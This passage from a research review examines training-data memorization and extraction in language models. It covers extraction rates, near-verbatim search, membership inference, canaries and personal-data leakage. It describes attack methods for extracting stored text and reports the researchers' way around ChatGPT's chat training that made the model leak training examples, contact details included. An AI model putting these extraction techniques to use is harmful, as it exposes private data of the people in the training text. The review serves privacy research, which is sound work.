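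In a test on 10,000 Enron emails from Pythia's training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails from the model with 2.8 billion parameters and 3.07% from the model with 12 billion. The maximums under top-k sampling were 9.04% and 16.07%. These are upper bounds rather than predictions, since they put no practical limit on the number of attempts. Even so, the gap between greedy decoding and the maximum was wider for the larger model, and it also widened for phone numbers with more copies in the training data.

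The greedy rate overstates how much someone can extract in only a few tries. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it took about 17 attempts per email for the share of emails with at least an even chance of appearing to reach the greedy rate. Limiting repeated queries can therefore reduce what an attacker gets, even though it leaves the weights unchanged.

The choice of test can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia with 1 billion parameters had a higher extraction rate than GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under sampling at every number of attempts. A company that relied on the greedy test to pick the safer model would have chosen GPT-Neo, the model that leaked more under sampling. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise reports that the usual extraction rate understates the threat by up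 to 2.14 times, and that averages can lead to different conclusions than analyzing sequences individually.

Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails that were not in the training data and found far fewer matches. This suggests that luck explains little of the original result, although a model might produce a passage it had never stored if given enough tries.

All of this assumes a model that writes from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, often several tokens at a time. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, found that filling in fewer tokens per step, over more steps, makes exact reproduction of training text more likely. When they gave both kinds of model the same prefixes, the diffusion models reproduced substantially less personal data.

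### Near-verbatim copies

An exact-match test also misses copies that differ by only a comma. To count these, a tester has to add up the probabilities of every continuation close enough to the original. There are too many to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens. Nearly all of them are nonsense that the model would never produce, but the tester doesn't know in advance which ones it is likely to produce.

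Sampling is a slow way to estimate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage nearly verbatim. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculate that a reliable estimate can take about 100,000 samples for a single passage. Their alternative is a search that, at each step, extends each of the 20 most probable partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. The search ends with up to 800 complete continuations and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The total can be too low, because the search may drop a close match along the way, but it can't be too high. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

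Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if the model's probability of generating it is at least one in a thousand. For a 50-token passage, this requires an average probability of about 87% per token. At least 41 of the 50 tokens must be the model's first choice, because any other token has a probability of at most 50%, and ten such tokens would bring the passage's probability below one in a thousand.

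They applied the method to OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. For the version with 32 billion parameters and 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, the rates were:

| | Greedy decoding | Probability of at least 0.1% under sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Match within five edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

Allowing for both sampling and small differences raised the measured rate about fourfold for the same model. The rates stayed near zero on Wikipedia articles written after the model's training.

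A trivial difference can hide a copy. In a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the largest Llama 2 model put a space after a dash where the original had none. The exact text can then have a probability of zero even though the model usually produces a version that any reader would call identical. The near-verbatim rate is therefore the better measure for novels and articles, but it can mislead for passwords and bank account numbers, since one wrong character usually makes them useless.

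### Tokens that the model ranks high but not first

When the next token of a stored text isn't the model's first choice, sampling produces it only by chance. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, tried to pick out the right token deliberately. To measure how often this would be needed, they first compared the last ten tokens of 7,000 training sequences with the first choices of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. All ten tokens matched in 10.5% of the sequences, and all but one or two matched in about another 19%.

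Membership decoding compares the model with a much smaller one from the same family, which has memorized less. Suppose the large model gives a common word a probability of 45% and the word from the training text 40%, while the small model gives them 50% and 5%. The common word is likely in any text of this kind. The other word is much likelier in the large model than in the small one, which suggests that the large model has memorized the training text. Membership decoding therefore chooses the word from the training text, while greedy decoding would choose the common one.

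Across the five Pythia models, the method recovered on average only 5% to 9% of the sequences with one such token, and under 1% of those with two. Greedy decoding recovers none of these by definition. The method also lost sequences that greedy decoding would have recovered, including about 13% of the fully top-ranked ones with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Going by the averages, it lost about 1.4% of all sequences and gained about 0.8%, so an attacker would have to use it alongside greedy decoding.

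A model can also sometimes guess an ending as short as ten tokens without having stored it. But in a test with 50-token endings, the method recovered 6% of the sequences with one token out of place. The method requires the probabilities of several candidate tokens at each step, so a provider can block it by returning only the chosen token.

### From GPT-2 to chat models

In the tests so far, the researchers prompted the model with part of its training text, which an outsider usually doesn't have. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), by Nicholas Carlini and others, showed that extraction was possible without it. The researchers extracted about 600 training sequences from the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and confirmed each by hand with web searches. That model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, in about 12 passes. The extraction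 worked even though the model's loss on its training text was only about 10% lower than on new text, which by the usual standard meant that it had learned general patterns and not individual documents.

Six hundred is a tiny fraction of the training data, and for some years it was unclear whether the count was low because GPT-2 leaked little or because researchers had checked too little of its output. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that limited checking was the main reason. They built a searchable index of nine terabytes of web text and counted every output that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with it, a threshold twice the length of the longest accidental overlap they had found in new articles. In a billion tokens of GPT-2's output, they found 165,628 different 50-token strings from the index.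 One long passage contains many such strings, so this count isn't directly comparable with the earlier six hundred, but it is far larger.

Knowing the beginning of a document helps an attacker extract text from it, but it isn't necessary. GPT-Neo completed 5,010 sequences when the researchers gave it the true prefix, and it also produced a little over a third of these when they prompted it with unrelated snippets of Wikipedia. The snippets also brought out 618 memorized sequences that the prefix test had missed.

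Training a model to hold a conversation at first seemed to nearly stop it from reproducing stored text. Nasr and colleagues collected 50 million tokens of output from the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT, and only 0.02% of them belonged to 50-token copies of web text. The figure was at least 0.85% for a presumably comparable OpenAI model without the chat training.

The researchers then found a way around the chat training, which had hidden the memorized text without removing it. The chat model began to output training text about 150 times as often as before, and three times as often as the model without chat training. For about $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different training examples, the longest over 4,000 characters. The examples included contact details of dozens of people and an exact bitcoin address, a random string that a model could not plausibly produce by chance.

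The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing that method, which worked only on that model as far as they knew. But *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that recovered thousands of training examples from commercial chat models. A low rate of copying in ordinary conversation is therefore poor evidence about what a chat model has stored.

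Recitation is difficult to suppress, perhaps partly because it uses the same parts of the network as ordinary writing. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) planted sequences in Pythia models and found no single trigger for their recitation. If there is none, many different prompts could set off the same passage, and blocking one prompt would leave the others.

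### Regurgitation in ordinary use

Most users aren't trying to extract stored text. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, 2024) studied how much existing text these users get anyway. They gave commercial and open-weight chat models 3,696 everyday writing tasks and compared the answers with ten terabytes of web text. Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that were already online. Records of real conversations with older models showed similar rates.

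Fifty characters is only about eight to ten words, so these matches include many stock phrases. To see how many, Aerni and colleagues collected new human writing on the same tasks. For short stories and explanations, the typical human text had no match, while the typical model output often did. Movie reviews were an exception on average, because some human reviewers had plagiarized. The researchers also asked each model for news articles about real events from before and after its training. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that memorization contributes a good deal but that much of the overlap would occur without it.

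Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. At that rate, a service that wrote a million answers a day would still produce about a hundred a day with a 1,000-character copy, and the users who received them would have no reason to suspect copying. Explanatory writing, such as tutorials and encyclopedia entries, contained three to ten times as much matching text as creative writing.

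These models' training data was secret, so the web text was only a stand-in for it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) avoided this problem in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* by testing three models whose complete training data is public. They counted outputs that matched the training data for at least 50 tokens, a much stricter standard than 50 characters, and compared ordinary sentences as prompts with the prefixes used in extraction tests.

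| What the model received | Outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

Ordinary sentences led to far less copying than the prefixes did. Repeated attempts made a long match more likely here too. With ten outputs per prompt, between 3.3% and 7.2% of the ordinary sentences led to a long match at least once.

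The high figure for no prompt comes from OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, and most of its long matches were coding exercises and other code. The models' unprompted output was mainly boilerplate with many copies in the training data, such as software licences, which nobody needs to keep secret. But 6.6% of the unprompted outputs from Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, contained a long string that appeared only once in the training data, compared with 5.1% of its outputs from prefixes.

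None of the three models had chat training, and Barmina and colleagues warn that it could raise or lower the rates. Few people use a chatbot without typing anything, so the figures for sentences are closer to real use, although real users also mention titles and authors, which the experiment left out.

Mireshghallah and Li argue that the risk of models reciting their original training data is overrated, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times in a huge training collection. The evidence mostly supports them for ordinary use, since long copies are uncommon and are largely boilerplate. It supports them less when someone is looking for a particular secret and can keep trying, because a program needs only a few hundred tries to find a passage that comes out once in two hundred attempts, even though that passage hardly ever appears by accident.

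## Telling memorized passages from predictable text

Most of these counts depend on matches between a model's output and its training data. But a model can produce matching text without having memorized it if the wording is common, the prompt reveals it, or the model guesses correctly.

### Matches without memorization

Short phrases in a model's output often match existing text by accident. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the example "two cups on the table". A model might have memorized this phrase from a particular novel, but anyone describing a kitchen could write it. Longer text can be just as predictable if it follows a pattern, such as counting from 1 to 100.

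A prompt can also supply the words, most plainly when it contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, tried this with the 32-billion-parameter chat version of OLMo 2. The model exactly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. It also repeated 70.6% of 3,000 passages from entries newer than its training data, so the first figure alone doesn't show memorization.

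Leaked words are harder to notice when they are scattered through the prompt. Cooper imagines a prompt that summarises a scene in which Frodo and his companion Sam decide to go down to a marsh. If the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and the book has the same eight words, the summary could explain the match, even though it looks too specific to be chance. The summary supplied the names and the marsh, and an ordinary writer could have filled in the rest.

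Even methods designed to measure memorization can count a sentence as memorized when the model never saw it. One published method searches for a prompt, often gibberish, that makes a model produce a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter. Using a slightly relaxed version of this method on Llama 2, Cooper and colleagues succeeded with both the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. The prompt for Brunson's remark was 22 tokens long, one fewer than the remark itself, and contained several of the same words. Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but this method can't show that it did.

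### The 50-token minimum

The usual safeguard is to count only long matches. Suppose a model that has never seen a passage would predict each token correctly 80% of the time. It would get ten tokens in a row right about 11% of the time, but fifty in a row only about once in 70,000 attempts.

Most researchers require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 English words, before they call a passage memorized. That is twice the longest accidental overlap that Nasr and colleagues found in new articles, excluding direct quotations. They also excluded repetitive output, such as blank space and lists of numbers, which can run past 50 tokens without any memorization. Some studies count much shorter matches, and Cooper disputes the headline figures of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* partly because they include matches of five words.

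The minimum is still a rule of thumb. It doesn't help when the prompt contains the passage, and it is the same for a legal disclaimer and a line of poetry, although a model can guess far more of the disclaimer. A better baseline is the model's performance on similar text that it could not have memorized.

### The matched comparison

Some earlier studies ran their tests on new text too, but mostly as an informal check. Cooper and colleagues turn this check into a rule for deciding when a result counts as memorization:

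1. Fix the procedure in advance, including the model, the decoding method, the prompts and the way of scoring.
2. Choose the candidates, which are the passages to test for memorization.
3. Choose controls, which are non-members as similar to the candidates as possible in source, format and length.
4. Score the candidates and the controls in exactly the same way. The score is usually the probability that the model gives to a suffix after its prefix.
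5. Use the controls' scores to set a threshold, and claim memorization only for candidates that score above it.

When the passages are a sample from a larger population, such as all of Wikipedia, the threshold comes from a conformal test. This is a statistical test that uses only the ranking of the scores. For N controls, each candidate gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

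A small p-value means that few or none of the controls score as high as the candidate. With 99 controls, p is 5/100, or 5%, if four of them score at least as high as the candidate, and 1/100, or 1%, if none does. So a researcher who accepts a false positive rate of 5% can claim memorization if the candidate scores strictly higher than the fifth-highest control. At 1%, the candidate has to score strictly higher than every control.

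If the candidate were a non-member chosen in the same way as the controls, its score would be equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would land in the top five 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution of scores, not only a bell curve. But the number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 99 controls, p can never fall below 1%, and a false positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

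The false-claim rate applies to each passage separately, so someone who tests 1,000 passages that the model never saw, at a 1% rate, should expect about ten false claims. With 5,000 controls and the simplest correction for multiple tests, a researcher could test at most 250 passages while keeping the chance of any false claim below 5%. This matters when testing a long list of documents to find out which ones a developer used.

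The comparison also handles prompts that contain the answer, so they need no special rule. With such prompts, the model repeats the controls as readily as the candidates, so no candidate can exceed the threshold the controls set.

### Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 without chat training. Its training data ends in December 2023. They drew 5,000 candidates from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and that cutoff, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. The model received a 50-token prefix from each passage and continued it by greedy decoding.

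With 10-token suffixes, the model exactly reproduced 7.54% of the candidates, and the controls gave a false positive rate of 1.84%. Predictability could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization, although the comparison can't show which matches those are. A researcher who tested only training text would have attributed all the matches to memorization.

With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 0.74% of the candidates and 0.04% of the controls. Only one of the 5,000 controls was reproduced, and it contained text from before the cutoff, so the model may have memorized it too. With single-token suffixes, the model got 65% of the candidates and 58% of the controls right.

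Long suffixes revealed more memorization than short ones, despite their lower figure. Cooper and colleagues set the false positive rate at 0.1%, so a candidate needed a higher probability than the fifth-highest of the 5,000 controls. For 10-token suffixes, that control had a probability of 95%, so only candidates that the model was almost certain to produce could pass. For 50-token suffixes, the threshold was about one in 112,000. After subtracting the false positive rate, they could claim memorization for 2.64% of the candidates with long suffixes and 1.06% of those with short ones.

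The result depends on the quality of the controls. Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained older text, and ten of these were among the highest-scoring, which made the test too strict. When a candidate had to beat every control, removing the twelve raised the measured rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

Poorly matched controls can cause the opposite error. An article from 2024 may be about people and events that the model has never read about, which makes its wording harder to predict than an older article's. The threshold would then be too low. Cooper and colleagues limited this mismatch by choosing candidates from the three years before the cutoff, but they acknowledge that some can remain. The true share of false positives for 10-token suffixes may therefore be higher than a quarter. For 50-token suffixes, mismatch is unlikely to explain a difference between 37 exact matches and one.

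### A census of four books

To measure how much of a particular book a model has memorized, which a sample of Wikipedia can't show, Cooper and colleagues scored every part of the book. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from Books3, which was part of its training data, and paired each with a book by the same author that came out after the model was trained.

The researchers divided each book into overlapping windows, each with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and calculated the probability of every suffix. They removed passages in which the newer book quoted older text. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", which the model had surely seen. They then took the highest remaining probability in the newer book, rounded it up to the next power of ten, and used it as the threshold for the older book.

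| Book in the training data | Newer book by the same author | Threshold | Share of the older book above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

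These thresholds are stricter than they look, because a probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens works out to an average of 38% per token. No passage of Dan Brown's own prose in *The Secret of Secrets* scored higher than that. A model that assigns a higher probability to a page of *The Da Vinci Code* probably stores something about that page.

The census has a weaker statistical basis than the Wikipedia test. Each threshold comes from the single best-scoring passage in one book, so there is no false positive rate, and a different control book might have given a different threshold. But the result for *The Da Vinci Code* doesn't depend much on the exact threshold, because 55.6% of the book would still pass at one 100,000 times higher. *Killer Instinct* was in the training data, yet only one window passed, so a model can train on a whole novel and retain almost nothing that this method can detect.

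Most of the memorized text would never appear in an output. Someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of producing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues took 100,000 attempts per passage as a realistic limit. With that many, the model could produce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% allowing for up to five edits per passage. Even these figures assume that the person already has the book, because every prompt is an excerpt from it.

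They therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it passes the matched comparison and someone can get it out within a stated number of attempts. For leaks, the 12.3% is more useful than the 68.5%, which describes what the weights store. The limit of 100,000 attempts isn't absolute. The search for near-verbatim copies takes about as much computation as 20 attempts, yet it recovered exact text covering 10.4% of the book, including 1.8% that random sampling would not have reached within the limit.

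### Text that the model never saw word for word

In the matched comparison, a high score counts as evidence that the passage was in the training data. An experiment in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) seems to undermine this. The researchers trained models of the GPT-2 design on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document, and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 sequences. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

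If a model can complete text that was not in its training data, completing a text doesn't prove that it was. But most of the sequences that the model could still complete after their deletion remained in the data in slightly different form. Liu and colleagues picked a few at random and found near-copies of every one that had escaped deletion. In a stricter test, they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence. The new model completed only about 1% of the sequences, and a larger share of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had composed a distinctive passage independently.

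The suffixes were also only 25 tokens long, half the usual minimum, and tests of this kind tend to pick up boilerplate. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a small version of OLMo 2 and found that many of the sequences the model could complete were software licences, which appear on websites in numerous slightly different copies.

Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate should count as a member, because the model was trained on the content even if a comma or a capital letter differs. In their test, a passage is a non-member only if the training data contains nothing within a stated distance of it. By that standard, most of the 40% are cases of memorization. The two groups are closer than Cooper and colleagues suggest. They present Liu and colleagues as arguing that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization, but Liu and colleagues report that completion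 and membership largely coincide, and mainly criticise defining membership by shared strings of tokens.

Their second experiment is harder to rebut. They took three recent texts of about 250 tokens each: part of a *New York Times* article, a Google blog post and a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. They made up to 2,000 garbled copies of each, replacing tokens with random ones in some copies and switching letters between upper and lower case in others. They then fine-tuned existing models on the garbled copies alone. Many of the models could then complete the original text. Even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the Karpathy post when about half the tokens in each copy were random.

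A copy with half its tokens replaced is far outside a tolerance of five edits, so the original would be a non-member under Cooper and colleagues' definition. A model can therefore reproduce a passage even if its training data never contained a close variant. The reproduction still counts as a leak, rather than luck or skill, because the garbled copies caused it. The researchers made every copy from the original, and the model could not have completed the passage without them.

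If a model recites a paragraph from a newspaper, it probably trained on that paragraph in some form, but that could have been a quotation on a blog, a bad transcription or several overlapping excerpts. The recitation therefore doesn't prove that the developer copied the newspaper's own page. For the same reason, finding no exact copies in the training data doesn't prove that the text was absent.

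### When the comparison fails

Sometimes no good controls exist. The Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in every large model's training data, and Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so there will be no new ones to compare them with. In such cases, Cooper and colleagues suggest using looser controls, such as other detective stories that the model has not seen, and narrowing the claim to match. If a Holmes passage is more predictable than those controls, that is weaker evidence of memorization than if it were more predictable than an unseen story by Conan Doyle.

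A passage that fails the test may still have been in the training data, and the model may even have memorized it. All 5,000 Wikipedia candidates were in OLMo 2's training data, yet about 97% of them failed at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The model may have memorized some of these but would produce them only from a different prompt.

The most precise version also needs the model's probabilities, which anyone can compute for an open-weight model but few companies provide for a production model. Without them, a tester has to generate text repeatedly and count matches, which misses the passages the model produces most rarely. Phone numbers and passwords are shorter than the 50-token minimum, so they require different tests.

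### Searching the training data

When the training data is public, a researcher can look for the source directly. The usual tool is a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. A program can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built on this principle by the Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo. The tool finds the longest stretches of the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and ranks the documents that contain them.

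A search can confirm that a source exists, which a probability can't do. It can also show how many copies there are. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text (*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, 2021). A model that outputs such a sentence has very likely memorized it, but nobody could trace the output to one page. Searching also helps find controls that contain older text.

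Finding a source doesn't show that it caused the output, because a stock phrase will turn up in many documents. The search for possible sources therefore works best alongside the matched comparison, which shows whether the model is more likely to produce the passage than similar text it has not seen.

Exact search also misses edited copies. In a test reported in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed the variables in code snippets and tried to trace each snippet to its source. OLMoTrace did well with snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. With snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source was ranked. Each new name broke the match, leaving short fragments that many other programs shared.

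Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they have to search the web or a public collection for the passage. If they find it, the model could have trained on it. If they don't, the developer may still have gotten it from a book, a licensed archive or a deleted page.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a text was in the training data without getting the model to output it. The simplest methods use the loss, since a model usually predicts text slightly better after training on it. But the loss can also be low because the text is easy to predict. Stronger methods correct for this by training many similar models, some with the text and some without, and checking which group the model in question resembles.

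Researchers usually report the accuracy of these methods as an AUC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest methods by training more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters. When the models trained once on a realistic amount of text, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It rose when models trained on the same text more than once. For one small model, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

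Nobody outside a large developer could afford to train hundreds of copies of a commercial model, and the cheaper methods often do little better than guessing. Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 for these methods, but those studies used text from before the model's cutoff as members and newer text as non-members. A method can score well on such a test by telling old text from new. Cooper and colleagues also use dates to choose their controls, so their test depends heavily on how closely the controls match the text being tested.

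In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by matching members and non-members and searching the training data to confirm that the non-members were absent. They tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models, and the best reached an AUC of 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of methods that need no labelled examples changed by as much as 0.42, more than the 0.18 gap between guessing and the best result. A confident result from such a method may therefore reflect only a text's topic or date.

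The conformal test is a form of membership inference, but it flags only the few passages that score above nearly all the controls. An AUC measures performance across all texts, including the great majority that leave little trace in the model's weights. Membership inference is therefore weak evidence that a developer used a particular document, and even weaker evidence of a leak. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well their method identified a text as training data and how easily they could extract it.

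## Leaked or invented: personal details, passwords and company secrets

Phone numbers, birth dates and login keys are too short to meet the 50-token minimum. A model can also invent realistic ones, so looking real is not evidence that the model stored a string. To tell a leak from an invention, someone has to find out who the detail belongs to and where the model could have gotten it.

### Four possible outcomes

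When a chatbot answers a request for the phone number of a person or business, there are four possibilities.

| What the chatbot gives | Is it a leak? | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| The person's true number, from a source | Yes, if the user should not have it | A stranger can call, trace or impersonate the person |
| A real number from a source, given for the wrong person or business | Yes, if the number is private | Strangers call its owner and may tell them private things |
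| An invented number that happens to belong to someone | No | Strangers call its owner and may tell them private things |
| An invented number that belongs to no one | No | The user wastes time, and a business may lose a customer |

The worst harm usually comes from true details. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chatbot Grok revealed an adult performer's legal name and birth date, which exposed her to harassment. Grok can search the web, so the details may have come from a search result rather than from the model's weights.

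If a chatbot gives out a private phone number, the owner may get unwanted calls whether the model copied the number from an old web page or made it up, and the owner can't tell which happened. Invented numbers can easily belong to real people. Suppose a country has a billion possible phone numbers and 100 million of them are in use. If a model picks numbers at random, one in ten will belong to somebody. The share may be higher in practice, because a model tends to follow the area codes and prefixes that are in use. The fact that a number in an answer is real is therefore weak evidence of a leak.

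A correct match between a name and a number is much stronger evidence of a leak. In the same country, a random number would belong to the person the user asked about only once in a billion attempts. Other details are far easier to guess. Someone who knows a person's birth year can guess the birthday about once in 365 tries. Many people have an email address that combines their first name, last name and a popular provider, so a model can get such an address right without ever having seen it.

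### Planted secrets and exposure

Developers can measure how well a model memorizes short strings by adding random secrets, called canaries, to its training data. Nicholas Carlini and others introduced this method in *The Secret Sharer* (2019), along with a score called exposure.

For example, a developer draws a nine-digit number at random and adds the sentence "The access number is 604318927" to the training text. After training, the developer gives the model the words "The access number is" and calculates the probability of each possible nine-digit number as the continuation. The developer then ranks the numbers from most to least probable and finds the position of the planted one:

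exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9, so that is the highest possible exposure in this example.

| Rank of the planted number | Exposure | Chance of ranking at least this high by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
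| 500,000,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

The last column holds because the developer drew the number at random, so a model that had not memorized it would be equally likely to rank it anywhere in the list. Exposure is therefore a form of the matched comparison in which the controls are all the numbers the developer didn't plant.

Scoring a billion numbers takes a lot of computation, so a developer can compare the canary with a random sample instead. If the canary scores better than all 9,999 numbers in a sample, the chance of that happening by luck is one in 10,000, which corresponds to an exposure of about 13. A sample of that size can't show whether the true exposure is higher.

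Exposure also indicates how many guesses an attacker would need. With an exposure of 19.9, someone who could rank all the numbers would have to try 1,000 of them before reaching the right one. That is easy if guesses are unlimited, but hard if an account locks after five wrong attempts. However, exposure depends only on the order of the candidates, so a number can rank first out of a billion and still be unlikely to appear in an ordinary answer.

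A canary has to be in the data before training, so testers can't use one to determine whether a finished chatbot leaked a particular person's number. They could rank the real number against others with the same prefix, but real numbers aren't always random. A business may have chosen one that is easy to remember, and a model may assign higher probability to such patterns without having stored that number. Canary results also apply only to similar text, and a model may treat a random number that appears once in a huge collection very differently from one that appears on fifty pages.

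### Details that the prompt gives away

Most studies of personal data test details that were in the training data. Researchers give the model the text that came before a phone number, or the name of the number's owner, and count how often the model produces the number. But the prompt may contain much of the answer. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of these successes remain when the prompt doesn't contain such clues.

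The researchers used mC4, a public collection of web text in many languages, and three models trained on it. They collected names with a matching email address and phone number from texts in 32 languages, keeping only texts with exactly one name. They then gave each model the 100 tokens before an address or number and checked whether greedy decoding produced that address or number.

| Model size | Email addresses reproduced | Phone numbers reproduced |
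|---|---|---|
| 0.56 billion parameters | 0.23% | 0.03% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| 13 billion parameters | 1.08% | 0.23% |

For each detail they also calculated how much of it the prompt gave away:

overlap = length of the longest string shared with the prompt ÷ length of the detail

If a web page lists a ten-digit fax number and then a phone number that differs only in the last digit, their overlap is 9/10, or 0.9. For the largest model, the average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it reproduced and 0.50 for those it didn't. For phone numbers, the corresponding averages were 0.85 and 0.18.

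When Luo and colleagues counted only email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell to nearly zero. Phone numbers came out only when the overlap was high. In many of these cases, as with the fax number, the prompt already contained almost all the digits.

The models did even worse when the prompt contained a person's name but not the original text. The largest model produced the right email address in 0.06% of attempts, and 143 of its 172 successes were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the person's name in a common format. The few phone numbers the models got right were all in response to Russian-language prompts that included the person's email address, which contained the same digits.

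A comparison with details that were not in the training data supports the same explanation. The average probability that the largest model gave to a detail rose with the overlap, and the pattern was much the same for new details as for those from the training data. Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated the privacy risk.

The conclusion is well supported for email addresses that follow a person's name, but less certain as a general claim about language models. The study tested three older models without chat training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The success rate for email addresses rose almost fivefold from the smallest model to the largest. Some of that increase may reflect better copying from the prompt, but other experiments have found that larger models memorize more. The main test also gave each model only one attempt with greedy decoding,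 which misses details that would come out after a few dozen samples.

The rate also depends on whose details are tested. Most of the details probably belong to ordinary people who appear on only a few web pages. Models usually need more copies than that to memorize a text, so we would expect a low rate. The rate may not be low for someone whose address appears on hundreds of pages, and Nasr and colleagues did recover real contact details of dozens of people from ChatGPT.

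Luo and colleagues also asked the models for lists of phone numbers and email addresses without naming anyone. Across 32 languages, the largest model's lists contained 2,074 real phone numbers and 140 real email addresses, less than 0.3% of what it produced. They call this negligible, noting that the output included many general addresses, such as those that begin with "info". But no overlap in these prompts could explain the phone numbers. A model that lists hundreds of thousands of numbers will include some real ones by luck, so counting the real ones doesn't distinguish luck from memorization. One check would be to count how many numbers from a similar set outside the training data appear in the same lists.

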